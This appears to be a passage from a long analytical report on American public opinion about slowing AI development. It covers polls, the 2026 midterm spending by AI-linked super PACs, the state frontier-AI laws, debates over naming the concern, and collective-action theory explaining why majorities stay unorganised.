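The CNN figures therefore show that a majority of voters say AI matters to them, but not how many would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. A rating of "crucial" also does not show what the voter wanted, though NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

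Candidates seem to have thought the issue could hurt them. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said at the Newsweek event that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo thought they were responding to public resistance, but this was an informed guess because he hadn't seen their private polling.

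Buchanan's poll also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Taken with the 1%, this suggests that voters would accept AI regulation but are putting little pressure on politicians to pass it, so a member of Congress would lose few supporters by either voting for strict rules or doing nothing.

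### Do people vote with their use?

People who want AI slowed may still use it, because giving it up alone would achieve nothing. This limits what sceptics who trust usage more than poll answers can infer from ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users worldwide.

If a billion people use a product equally, a person who gives it up reduces demand by a billionth but loses all its benefits. This is a form of the free-rider problem, the incentive to leave the work to others when everyone will share the result. The same reasoning explains why someone can drive to work and still vote for a petrol tax.

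Not using AI is also weak evidence of opposing it, since most non-users aren't boycotting it. Of the 51% of American adults who don't use chatbots, 60% told Pew in February that they weren't interested, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. That is about 31% of all adults (0.60 × 51).

Economists have shown with real money that people can use a product and wish it did not exist, so usage alone does not show that they are glad to have it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, offered American college students payments to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok while their classmates kept it, and $47 for Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including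 themselves, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

The result may not carry over to chatbots. Students use TikTok largely because their friends do, whereas a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends don't use it. But AI also creates competitive pressure, for example on a student whose classmates write faster with it. Researchers could run the same experiment with chatbot users, asking how much they would need to be paid to stop using chatbots alone, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for everybody to stop, or for the next generation of models to be delayed by two years.

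If users want AI slowed but feel unable to do anything alone, many would probably support a delay that binds everyone, even if they lose something by it. If they say "too fast" only because it sounds prudent, support would probably fall once the delay means going without a better product. A referendum on such a delay would be an even stronger test. The local ballots are the closest so far, but few of the people who voted against a data centre stood to lose their chatbot.

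AI use does matter politically in one way. People who rely on a chatbot every day could lose out under a badly written law, and the industry can speak to them directly.

### Do governments follow majorities?

Political scientists disagree about how often majorities get what they want, and part of the disagreement is about salience, or how much an issue matters to voters. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. He found that managers usually got the rules they preferred, under both left-wing and right-wing governments.

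Culpepper's explanation is that few voters follow takeover law, so politicians gain nothing by mastering it. They defer to managers' expertise, journalists rely on businesspeople to explain the subject, and officials often settle the details in informal committees on which companies sit. Managers lose some of these advantages once voters start to pay attention, because a politician can then win votes by opposing business. Culpepper contrasts takeover law with executive pay, which is about as technical but makes people angry. Managers had a harder time keeping control of that issue.

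In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and recorded the positions of major interest groups. Average citizens' views seemed to matter when considered alone. When the researchers put all three groups into one model, the effect of average citizens' views fell almost to zero, while the affluent and the interest groups each kept a substantial influence.

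Critics accept the data but dispute what it means. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) pointed out that majorities of the middle and of the affluent agreed on about nine in ten of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The political scientist Omar Bashir noted that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did. Gilens and Page reply that citizens who get their way only when richer people happen to agree with them are lucky and have no influence of their own.

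For AI, the dispute matters less than the uncontested finding that the American system is slow to change anything. In Gilens and Page's data, even proposals with 80% support became policy only about 43% of the time. Data for Progress found 68% support for the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar. Judging by Gilens and Page's data, a proposal with that much support would more likely fail than pass within four years, whether or not AI companies lobbied against it. The absence of a federal law three years after the pause letter is therefore weak evidence that the public's concern is shallow, and equally weak evidence that companies have captured Congress.

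### Laws, bills and an accord

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models. California adopted its law in September 2025 and New York followed that December. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation, which the two laws modestly provide, and about half want a slowdown, which the laws do not provide.

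Congress has passed neither a slowdown nor a general law on frontier AI. The Sanders-Casar bill had not become law by early December 2026. Congress has also not passed what industry most wanted, a national standard that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Child-safety groups had opposed the provision, as had governors and attorneys general of both parties. An attempt to add a similar block to that year's military spending bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

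Culpepper's argument fits much of this record. The industry did worst in the local ballots, where voters themselves decided a question they cared about. It did better in the White House, where the companies and the administration negotiated the Accord, a voluntary agreement of the informal kind that Culpepper found businesses prefer. The Accord's timing also suggests that public attention had begun to matter. The signing came in the last weeks of an election campaign, three weeks after Coxon's resignation and two months after the break-ins. Companies facing growing public debate have good reason to offer voluntary rules before a legislature writes binding ones, though security worries inside the government could have produced the same agreement.

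The state laws fit the idea of quiet politics less well, because few voters followed them and that should have favoured the companies. One reason it didn't is that the companies disagreed. Anthropic endorsed California's law, while much of the industry wanted a single light federal standard. When companies want different things, their expertise and access don't all support the same position, and legislators can choose which company to believe.

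### Campaign money

The split in the industry shows most clearly in what the two sides spent on the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums), wants light federal rules. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its money comes partly from Anthropic. NDTV Profit gives these totals:

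| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

The success rates, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and many of them had little record on AI.

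The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, was running for Congress. The two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, 42% of their total spending on primaries, according to an analysis of campaign finance records by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By NDTV Profit's slightly higher count, Public First spent about $15 million for Bores and Leading the Future about $8 million against him, but he still lost. One defeat in one district, in a race that also involved other issues, is poor evidence that regulating AI is unpopular.

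Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, Bot Mutiny reported, and in late October Leading the Future still had $34 million left. The group told reporters that primaries were a better place to build candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) presents the change of tactics as a response to a backlash in both parties. Both explanations fit Culpepper's account, since primaries draw fewer voters and less attention than general elections, and a donor who expects the public to be hostile would rather spend there. An exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where allied groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points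 in 2024.

Neither network represented the people who want AI slowed. NDTV Profit described both as "unabashed promoters of AI", so the best-funded argument in the campaign was over how to regulate an industry that both sides want to grow. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group seeking stronger safeguards, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. One way the majority in the polls is unorganised is that it has no donor on the scale of either network.

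### What a new law would do to opinion

Even a successful campaign could shrink the majority that made it possible. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared American spending on defence and social programmes with survey answers on whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. When spending went up, fewer people asked for more. He compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat while a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In his notation:

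R = P* − P

A poll that asks whether there is too little regulation measures the difference between how much regulation people want and how much they think they have. Support for more regulation can fall because people think there is now more of it, even if the amount they want hasn't changed.

The Annenberg and Quinnipiac questions on AI regulation are of this kind, so the demand they record depends partly on how little people think the government has done. Wlezien's model predicts that the share saying "too little" would drop if Congress passed a law in 2027. Campaigners might mistake the drop for a loss of support, and companies would probably present it as one. Answers to the pace question should shift in a similar way if people came to believe that development had slowed.

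The thermostatic model only works if people notice what the government does. They notice defence budgets and wars, but many Americans have probably never heard of California's law on frontier AI. The White House Accord was much bigger news, yet demand for more regulation was about as high in October, after the signing, as it had been in the summer. Either most people had not heard of the Accord, or they had and did not think a voluntary agreement was enough. A pollster could find out by first asking people whether they had heard of the Accord, then asking about regulation.

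## Do people lack a name for their concern?

Some campaigners believe that worry about technology stays politically weak as long as people have no word for it. In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology promoted the phrase "human downgrading" for what the technology industry does to people's lives, and told Wired that the problems would not go away without "the language as a lever", according to IAPP's *Is tech 'downgrading humans'?*. The essay *Technology is Downgrading Humanity* argues that without a common name for connected problems, people trying to solve them "end up working in silos". The Center for Humane Technology's *Stop the AI Drift* applies the argument to AI: "By naming this erosion, we can defend against it."

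This erosion happens to people who lean on AI, such as a teenager who would rather talk to a chatbot than to a friend. It would continue even if every company stopped training new models tomorrow. So these statements don't amount to the claim that a majority wants AI development slowed and lacks a word for that wish. That claim combines an argument about names with poll results on the pace of AI development, and it needs separate evidence.

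Lacking a name for a concern could mean that people cannot say what worries them, or that they can name each worry but not what the worries have in common. It could also mean that they can do both but have no word for the position or for the people who hold it.

### Why a name might matter

In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), Betty Friedan wrote about American housewives who were unhappy despite having the homes and children they had learned to want. Many thought something was wrong with them. Friedan called their unhappiness "the problem that has no name", and the phrase became its name because readers could see that other women felt the same. Nichols notes in *The Problem We Ignore Because It Freaks Us Out* that Friedan focused on middle-class white women like herself. Women who had always worked for wages were hardly confined to the home, so a name drawn from one group's life can fit others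 badly.

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the start of a legal dispute into three steps. People first see an experience as an injury, which the paper calls naming. They then blame somebody for it, and finally make a claim by asking whoever is responsible for a remedy. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and could seek compensation only once they saw this as a disease. People can drop out at any step. For example, a worker who loses her job to software may know exactly what happened and still blame herself for not retraining.

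The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that a society may have no concept for an experience because the people who have it are shut out of the professions that produce concepts, such as law, journalism and scholarship. Her theory fits concern about AI poorly, because the people who worry about AI include Nobel laureates, union leaders and half of the general public, and they have been writing about it for years.

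The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford (1988) identified three framing tasks for social movements, which are to explain what is wrong, what should be done about it, and why people should act. "AI is developing too fast" covers part of the first task but leaves out who is at fault and what a listener could do.

### How "sexual harassment" got its name

Fricker's main example, which Susan Brownmiller recounts in her memoir *In Our Time* (1999), is also a good test of whether a word can start a movement. Carmita Wood had worked for eight years in a physics department at Cornell University, where a prominent professor kept touching her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She was too embarrassed to explain and said her reasons were personal, and her claim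 failed.

Wood asked Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work, for help. Farley's students had already been telling one another about sexual advances in their summer jobs. Farley and her colleagues found lawyers for Wood's appeal and decided to hold a public meeting where women would describe what had happened to them. For the posters, they considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but wanted a term that covered subtle as well as blatant behaviour. Somebody suggested "harassment", and everyone agreed at once. In May 1975 about 275 women came to the meeting in Ithaca, New York.

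The organisers, the legal appeal and the planned meeting therefore came before the word. Women had also begun to sue without it. Paulette Barnes said she had lost her job at the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing her supervisor's advances, and in 1974 a judge dismissed her case as a matter of personal relations.

The word was useful. The New York Times used it in a headline that August, and a year later Redbook magazine could ask its readers about harassment and get some 9,000 replies. But Wood still lost her appeal. Barnes won hers in 1977, when an appeals court accepted that an employer discriminates by sex if it lets a supervisor punish a woman for refusing him. In Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's terms, naming the problem mattered less in court than shifting the blame from one man to his employer.

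The philosopher Rebecca Mason disputed Fricker's reading in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011). She argued that women like Wood understood well enough that men were mistreating them, and that the people with power over them were the ones who lacked the concept. On her reading, a new word mostly helps outsiders understand a group.

A name can also exist for years before a movement forms around it. The activist Tarana Burke began using "Me Too" in 2006 in her work with survivors of sexual violence, and it became famous in October 2017, after newspapers reported accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Neither case rules out that a good name helps a movement grow faster. But campaigners who hope the right word will produce an organisation seem to have the usual order backwards.

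### Can people say what worries them?

Americans have little trouble saying what they fear from AI. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, Pew found that 57% rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and asked them to write down the main reason, with no list to choose from. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, sorted the answers into themes, including these four:

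| Reason given for rating the risks high | Share of those asked | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will erode human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| It will be harder to get accurate information | 18% | 10% |
| People may not be able to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for crime and other bad purposes | 11% | 6% |

The last column multiplies each share by 0.57. The answers Pew quotes are fluent. A teacher listed the abilities she believed AI was "slowly taking over from us". A man in his sixties expected the technology to "advance rapidly and outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes", which is an objection to pace in ordinary English.

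People name jobs as a concern just as easily. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment, one of the concerns people mentioned most often.

So people can say what worries them, but more of them recognise a concern when asked about it than volunteer it. About 10% of adults gave loss of control as a reason in Pew's survey, while about 80% told AP-NORC in September 2026 that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. Some of the gap comes from the questions. Pew asked only for a main reason, and only of people who saw high risks, whereas AP-NORC read out the aim and invited approval. The summer's break-ins may also have raised AP-NORC's figure. But part of the gap could be a concern that people hold and would not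 think to mention, which is roughly what Harris believes. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), he said that viewers of *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary he appeared in, already sensed what social media was doing to them but "didn't have the words for it".

People can describe their concern about AI more easily than they can say who is to blame for it. When Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* asked Americans for their views on AI in their own words, most had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Many answers were mixed. A 28-year-old man in New Jersey said that AI was both helpful and dangerous and that he did not know how much longer he could support it, but he did not blame anyone or make any demand.

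### Do the worries have anything in common?

Harris has long complained that public anger at technology is scattered. In *Humane*, a talk about the industry before the AI boom, he called it "a kind of cacophony of grievances and scandals" and asked his audience to agree on the underlying problem. Waging Nonviolence (2025), an outlet for activists, similarly asked an AI safety movement to link the Hollywood writers' strike to walkouts by technology workers, and wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings about human extinction.

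There is some evidence that people's worries about AI are already connected. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychological research and tools, in which 403 Americans rated how much each of 16 possible problems with AI concerned them. People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

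The study presents these as two separate pieces of evidence, but they are nearly the same one. If every pair among 16 items had a correlation of 0.48, the share of variation explained by one factor would be:

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 0.51

The meaning of the common factor is less clear. It could be a general attitude to AI that people have never had to put into words. But all 16 ratings would also move together if some people worry about most things or choose high numbers on any scale. Researchers could test this by also asking about a few worries unrelated to AI, such as crime or food additives. If those correlated with the AI worries almost as strongly as the AI worries do with each other, the factor would be weak evidence of an attitude to AI.

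The list also had no item about the speed of development, so even if the worries do share a common factor, it might not be an objection to pace. The highest-rated worries were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, followed by lost jobs, and a government could act on all four without slowing frontier research.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one part of a system that is making their lives less secure, and they suspect that this wider system, rather than AI itself, connects people's worries. In their five-country survey, women and people on lower incomes were the most concerned about AI's negative effects. Better-off people were more optimistic, and other research finds that they also trust institutions more. This evidence is indirect because it rests on who worries, not on how they explain their worry. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a name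 for opposition to AI would misidentify people's concern, and a politician who attacks billionaires would be closer to what people feel than a campaigner who attacks the pace of research.

Others doubt that there is a single movement to join. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, sorted hostility to AI into at least seven camps, including people who despise AI-generated "slop", people who want to protect children, and opponents of data centres. ZNetwork's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* made a similar point in the protesters' defence, arguing that they belong to no single coordinated movement and do not necessarily share politics, interests or even criticisms.

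### The names on offer

Campaigners have many names for the position and for the people who hold it. The table compares the main ones, along with three labels that come from opponents or began as insults.

| Name | What it covers | Does it ask for slower development? | Whom it may put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A halt to training more capable AI until people know how to control it | Yes | Those who want a permanent ban, and those who hear it as "stop" |
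| AI safety | Anything from biased software to human extinction | Sometimes | People who distrust the companies that also use the term |
| Pro-human | Human control, children, jobs, concentrated power | Not in itself | People who use AI happily and resent being cast as anti-human |
| Human movement | Personal habits, boycotts and laws | Not in itself | People who want one clear demand |
| AI Drift | Loss of skills, relationships and identity through using AI | No | People who fear catastrophe more than dependence |
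| Team Human | An international slowdown | Yes | People who fear that China would not join in |
| Luddite | Resistance to machines that harm workers | No | Most people who like technology |
| Doomer | Belief that AI will probably end in disaster | Often | Nearly everyone who doesn't expect disaster |
| Decel | Wanting technology to develop more slowly | Yes | Anyone who thinks of slowness as failure |

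"Pause" is the clearest of the campaigners' names, and pollsters have tested the policy many times, finding that between about half and nearly two-thirds of Americans support it. But the name is too precise to cover every campaigner's aim. PauseAI wants a treaty that would last "until we know how to retain control", as its founder, Joep Meindertsma, told Built In's *Anti-AI Explained*. Another protest group, Stop AI, thinks this does not go far enough and wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

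"AI safety" has the opposite problem, because the term covers too many different concerns. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who feared extinction chose the name and that groups with smaller concerns then took it over. Someone who says she supports AI safety today might want a ban on superintelligence or a better content filter.

The label "pro-human" has attracted the widest coalition. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced a declaration of 33 principles whose supporters range from the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise it, says its campaign is not against technology, according to The National (2026). The institute's polling found that 83% agreed with the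 principle "Humanity must remain in control of AI", and 77% with one against exploiting children. Few people would reject these principles, and the polling format encourages agreement. The results also don't show whether anybody would call themselves pro-human.

The name "pro-human" is also broad enough that people who want to halt AI development and people who want a better AI product can both use it sincerely. PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), while the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 organisations, plans to design "a pro-human AI stack", which means building AI systems of its own.

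Harris has said that the "human movement" speaks for the 99% of people whom the present course of AI would disempower, against the 1% who would gain. But about a third of adults in AP-NORC's September poll thought the pace of AI development was right or too slow, so the 99% includes many people who do not object to the pace.

"Team Human" sounds equally vague, but it is attached to a specific demand. In October 2026, online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers asked their followers to sign a statement saying that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the campaign, plans to deliver the signatures to legislators. The number of signatures will be a better measure than any poll of whether such a name leads people to support the demand.

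### What opponents call them

People who lack a name for their concern may get one from their critics. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have dismissed the Future of Life Institute's work as "AI doomerism". But the label no longer identifies a position if even the head of a leading AI company can sound like a doomer. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reported that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeated his warning of a serious employment crisis, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing" and said that doomerism hadn't helped.

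*Some reasons to not say doomer* proposes "AI pessimist" for people who think a bad outcome is likely and "AI concerned" for those who think it possible enough to worry about. It also gives a reason to avoid short names altogether. A long description such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about" is awkward to use, which discourages talk about types of people and leaves more room for arguments. Lacking a short name would be unhelpful to a campaign that wants members, but might not be to one trying to persuade legislators.

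Some critics of AI have adopted "Luddite", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) mentions a group of young New Yorkers who call themselves the Luddite Club, and The Wall Street Journal's description of 2026 as "Hot Luddite Summer". The journalist Brian Merchant told Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) that the original Luddites opposed technology "being used to exploit people", and Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* defends them on similar grounds. Groups have taken over insults before. A British newspaper coined "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle militant campaigners for women's votes, who then used the name themselves. But a name whose history has to be explained each time is hard to spread, and Merchant's history is about who benefits from machines,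 not how quickly they improve.

"Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult from the online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, but it is the label that best fits what the pace question measures. Taken literally, it would apply to the 55% of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be a good thing, though probably few of them have heard it.

A clumsy name is not a great obstacle. A commenter replying to *Anti-Foom*, a forum post about names for the AI cause, pointed out that "Brexit" began as a play on "Grexit" and that "YIMBY" (yes in my back yard) is a silly joke on another silly name, yet both did well. A good name also does not keep a majority together. Gallup found that 78% of Americans called themselves environmentalists in 1991, with Democrats and Republicans equally likely to do so. By 2016 the share had fallen to 42%, and Republicans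 were half as likely as Democrats to accept the label. A name for opposition to fast AI could become tied to one party in the same way, and the growing gap between the parties on the pace of AI makes that a serious risk.

Social media is another counterexample. The Center for Humane Technology notes with approval that Australia, Denmark, Spain and France have all moved to ban it for younger teenagers. The Center's term "human downgrading" never became widely known, but parents who supported the bans needed no word for themselves because they had a specific harm to object to and a specific remedy to support.

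Pollsters seem not to have tested whether people would accept any of these names for themselves. They could give random groups of respondents different names, ask whether each person accepts the one given, and then ask about the pace of AI development. Most people who say "too fast" would accept a useful name, and most others would refuse it. Offering everyone a statement to sign would show whether the name changes what people do.

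### Jobs and children, or extinction?

A movement also has to decide which harm to put first. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about concrete harms rather than human extinction. They argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

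To test this, the researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions that each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person therefore saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18).

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group is overstated. It was the worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

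The method measures which messages people prefer, but the paper's focus groups suggest that a preferred message may not move anyone to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs and could name the harm, but they blamed no one for it, rarely connected it to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd sentence about an AI therapist was enough to lower the whole mental health theme's score, which was otherwise about average.

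A possible counterexample is Harris's favourite precedent, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It drew an enormous audience, and he credits it with helping to bring about arms control talks. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, since everyone knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. By that reasoning, their own result may be out of date, because they ran the test before the break-ins of July 2026 gave campaigners real incidents to describe. Loss of control might do better in the same test now.

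A more basic objection is that a different message produces a different demand. Palladium's complaint about "AI safety" describes how people join for their own reasons and the shared name comes to mean what most of them want. A parent who joins to protect children will ask for age limits on chatbots. A worker who joins over jobs may want retraining, a tax on automation or a union contract. Congress could grant all of these demands while companies kept training frontier models at the same speed.

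Critics of the campaigners question their honesty. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but concern about organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. The objection is strong against a group that cares only about extinction but talks only about harm to children, and weaker against one that believes both dangers are real and chooses which to mention first, as most political campaigns do.

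Trippenbach and colleagues expect attention to everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for stricter rules of every kind. Their one piece of evidence is that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and extinction warnings of 2023, but rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The rise came from a concrete harm, but the people searching may have wanted rules only for chatbots.

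## Why do people who share a worry often stay unorganised?

People who agree about a problem usually don't act on it together, even when they can describe it well. Even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population, according to the review *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015). Between 2002 and 2010, 6% or 7% of people in 16 European countries said they had joined a lawful demonstration on any subject in the past year, and about a quarter had signed a petition. Large majorities in polls therefore often coincide with small protests, whether or not the majority feels strongly. Social scientists have several explanations for this, which give campaigners different problems to solve.

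### What one more marcher changes

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If AI development slows, it slows for everyone, including people who did nothing to bring that about. A person who thinks only of her own interests will therefore take part only if

b × Δp > c

where b is what she would gain from success, Δp is how much her taking part raises the chance of success, and c is what taking part costs her.

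Suppose a country has 100 million people who want AI slowed. Each would gain the equivalent of $1,000 from a slowdown, and joining a march costs each of them $50 in time and fares. Suppose too that success is certain if all of them march and impossible if none do, and that every marcher adds equally to the odds. Then Δp is one in 100 million, and the expected gain from marching is:

$1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = $0.00001

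The cost of taking part is five million times the expected gain. Even a woman who believes that a slowdown would save her life, and who values her life at $10 million, has an expected gain of only ten cents.

The same inequality can favour a company. If a firm expects to lose $10 billion from a slowdown, and thinks $50 million of political spending would make one less likely by one percentage point, its expected gain is $100 million, twice the cost. Olson concluded that democracies tend to over-represent tightly knit minorities at the expense of loosely connected majorities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. That fits the midterm elections, in which the people who want AI slowed had no large donor.

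Researchers measured the free-rider problem near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where an accident in March 1979 led to the temporary evacuation of more than 150,000 people. Residents formed an organisation to keep the plant closed and monitor the clean-up. Of the residents who agreed with those goals, 13% took part in its activities, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements. The sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland asked the other 87% why they had not:

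| Reason for not taking part | Share of non-participants who agreed with the goals |
|---|---|
| Did not know the organisation existed | 26% |
| Family and personal preoccupations | 18% |
| Opposed to joining any group | 9% |
| Nobody invited them | 8% |
| Economic pressures | 7% |
| Disagreed with the tactics | 6% |
| Felt politically powerless | 5% |
| Thought others could do the work | 5% |
| Other reasons | 16% |

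Only one in twenty respondents gave the reason closest to Olson's theory. The true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit leaving the work to their neighbours, and "personal preoccupations" can be a polite way of saying so. But a third of respondents (26% plus 8%) did not know about the organisation or had not been invited, and the inequality does not include either reason.

A more basic criticism is that if people followed the inequality, there would be no mass movements, yet there have been many. Klandermans says that Olson's theory explains why people stay away but does poorly at explaining why some take part. Olson's answer was that organisations offer rewards only to contributors, as when a trade union gives its members cheaper insurance. The sociologist Pamela Oliver replied that somebody has to pay for the rewards, and everyone would rather leave that to others too.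 Money and goods also seem to matter less to activists than doing what they think is right and spending time with people they like.

The calculation changes a great deal if the woman deciding whether to march feels a duty to the other sympathisers and counts their gains too. Their combined gain from a slowdown is 100 million × $1,000, or $100 billion, so a one in 100 million chance of bringing it about is worth $1,000. If she values a stranger's gain at more than 5% of her own, marching is worth the $50 cost. The number of sympathisers no longer matters, because each additional one lowers her effect on the odds but adds another person who would benefit, and the two effects cancel out.

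This calculation depends on her believing that marching has some effect. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI, would put Δp at zero, so concern for others would not lead him to march, however strong it was. People are more likely to join a protest the more effective they think it is, according to *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013). Their belief that the group can succeed seems to matter more than their belief that they can make a difference personally.

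The same review found that people who identify strongly with a group, such as farmers who identify with other farmers, are more likely to protest on its behalf. People who want AI slowed have no such identity yet, which is the best argument for giving them a name. The review also found that people who are cynical about politics are the most active of all if they feel the authorities treat them unfairly, and the least active if they feel fairly treated. Many Americans trust neither party on AI, so whether they act may depend on whether they come to see the speed of AI as an injustice that somebody is doing to them.

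### Money, staff and existing groups

Telling people that an organisation exists and inviting them to join takes staff and money. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, made this the centre of their theory. Earlier sociologists had looked for the origins of movements in people's discontent. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to support a movement, provided that the movement is well organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite. On that assumption, discontent can't explain why a movement appears in one decade and not in another, but changes in the supply of money, labour and organisations can.

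"Resource Mobilization and Social Movements" (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) defines a social movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favour changing society, and accepts that a movement might have no organised group to represent it. By that definition, the Americans who want AI slowed are already a social movement. Campaigners who say that a majority lacks only an organisation are describing a common situation, but they greatly understate how hard it is to organise.

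Their example was Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. When the bill was already before Congress, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, claimed that older people weren't complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, then organised older people to support the bill. They surely needed help with medical costs, but they didn't organise until an ally with money and political experience brought them together.

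McCarthy and Zald went further, arguing that organisations can sometimes define, create and manipulate grievances. If so, a sudden growth in groups opposing fast AI development would be evidence that somebody had started funding them, and only weak evidence that public opinion had changed. AI companies could use this argument against campaigners, though it applies equally to industry-funded groups.

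Working through existing groups is easier than building new ones. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, the clergy who led the bus boycott had churches with regular meetings, finance committees and trusted speakers, and used them to support the boycott. Campaigners against fast AI development could approach unions, churches and parents' associations in the same way. Klandermans warns that an organisation recruited this way may use the campaign for its own ends.

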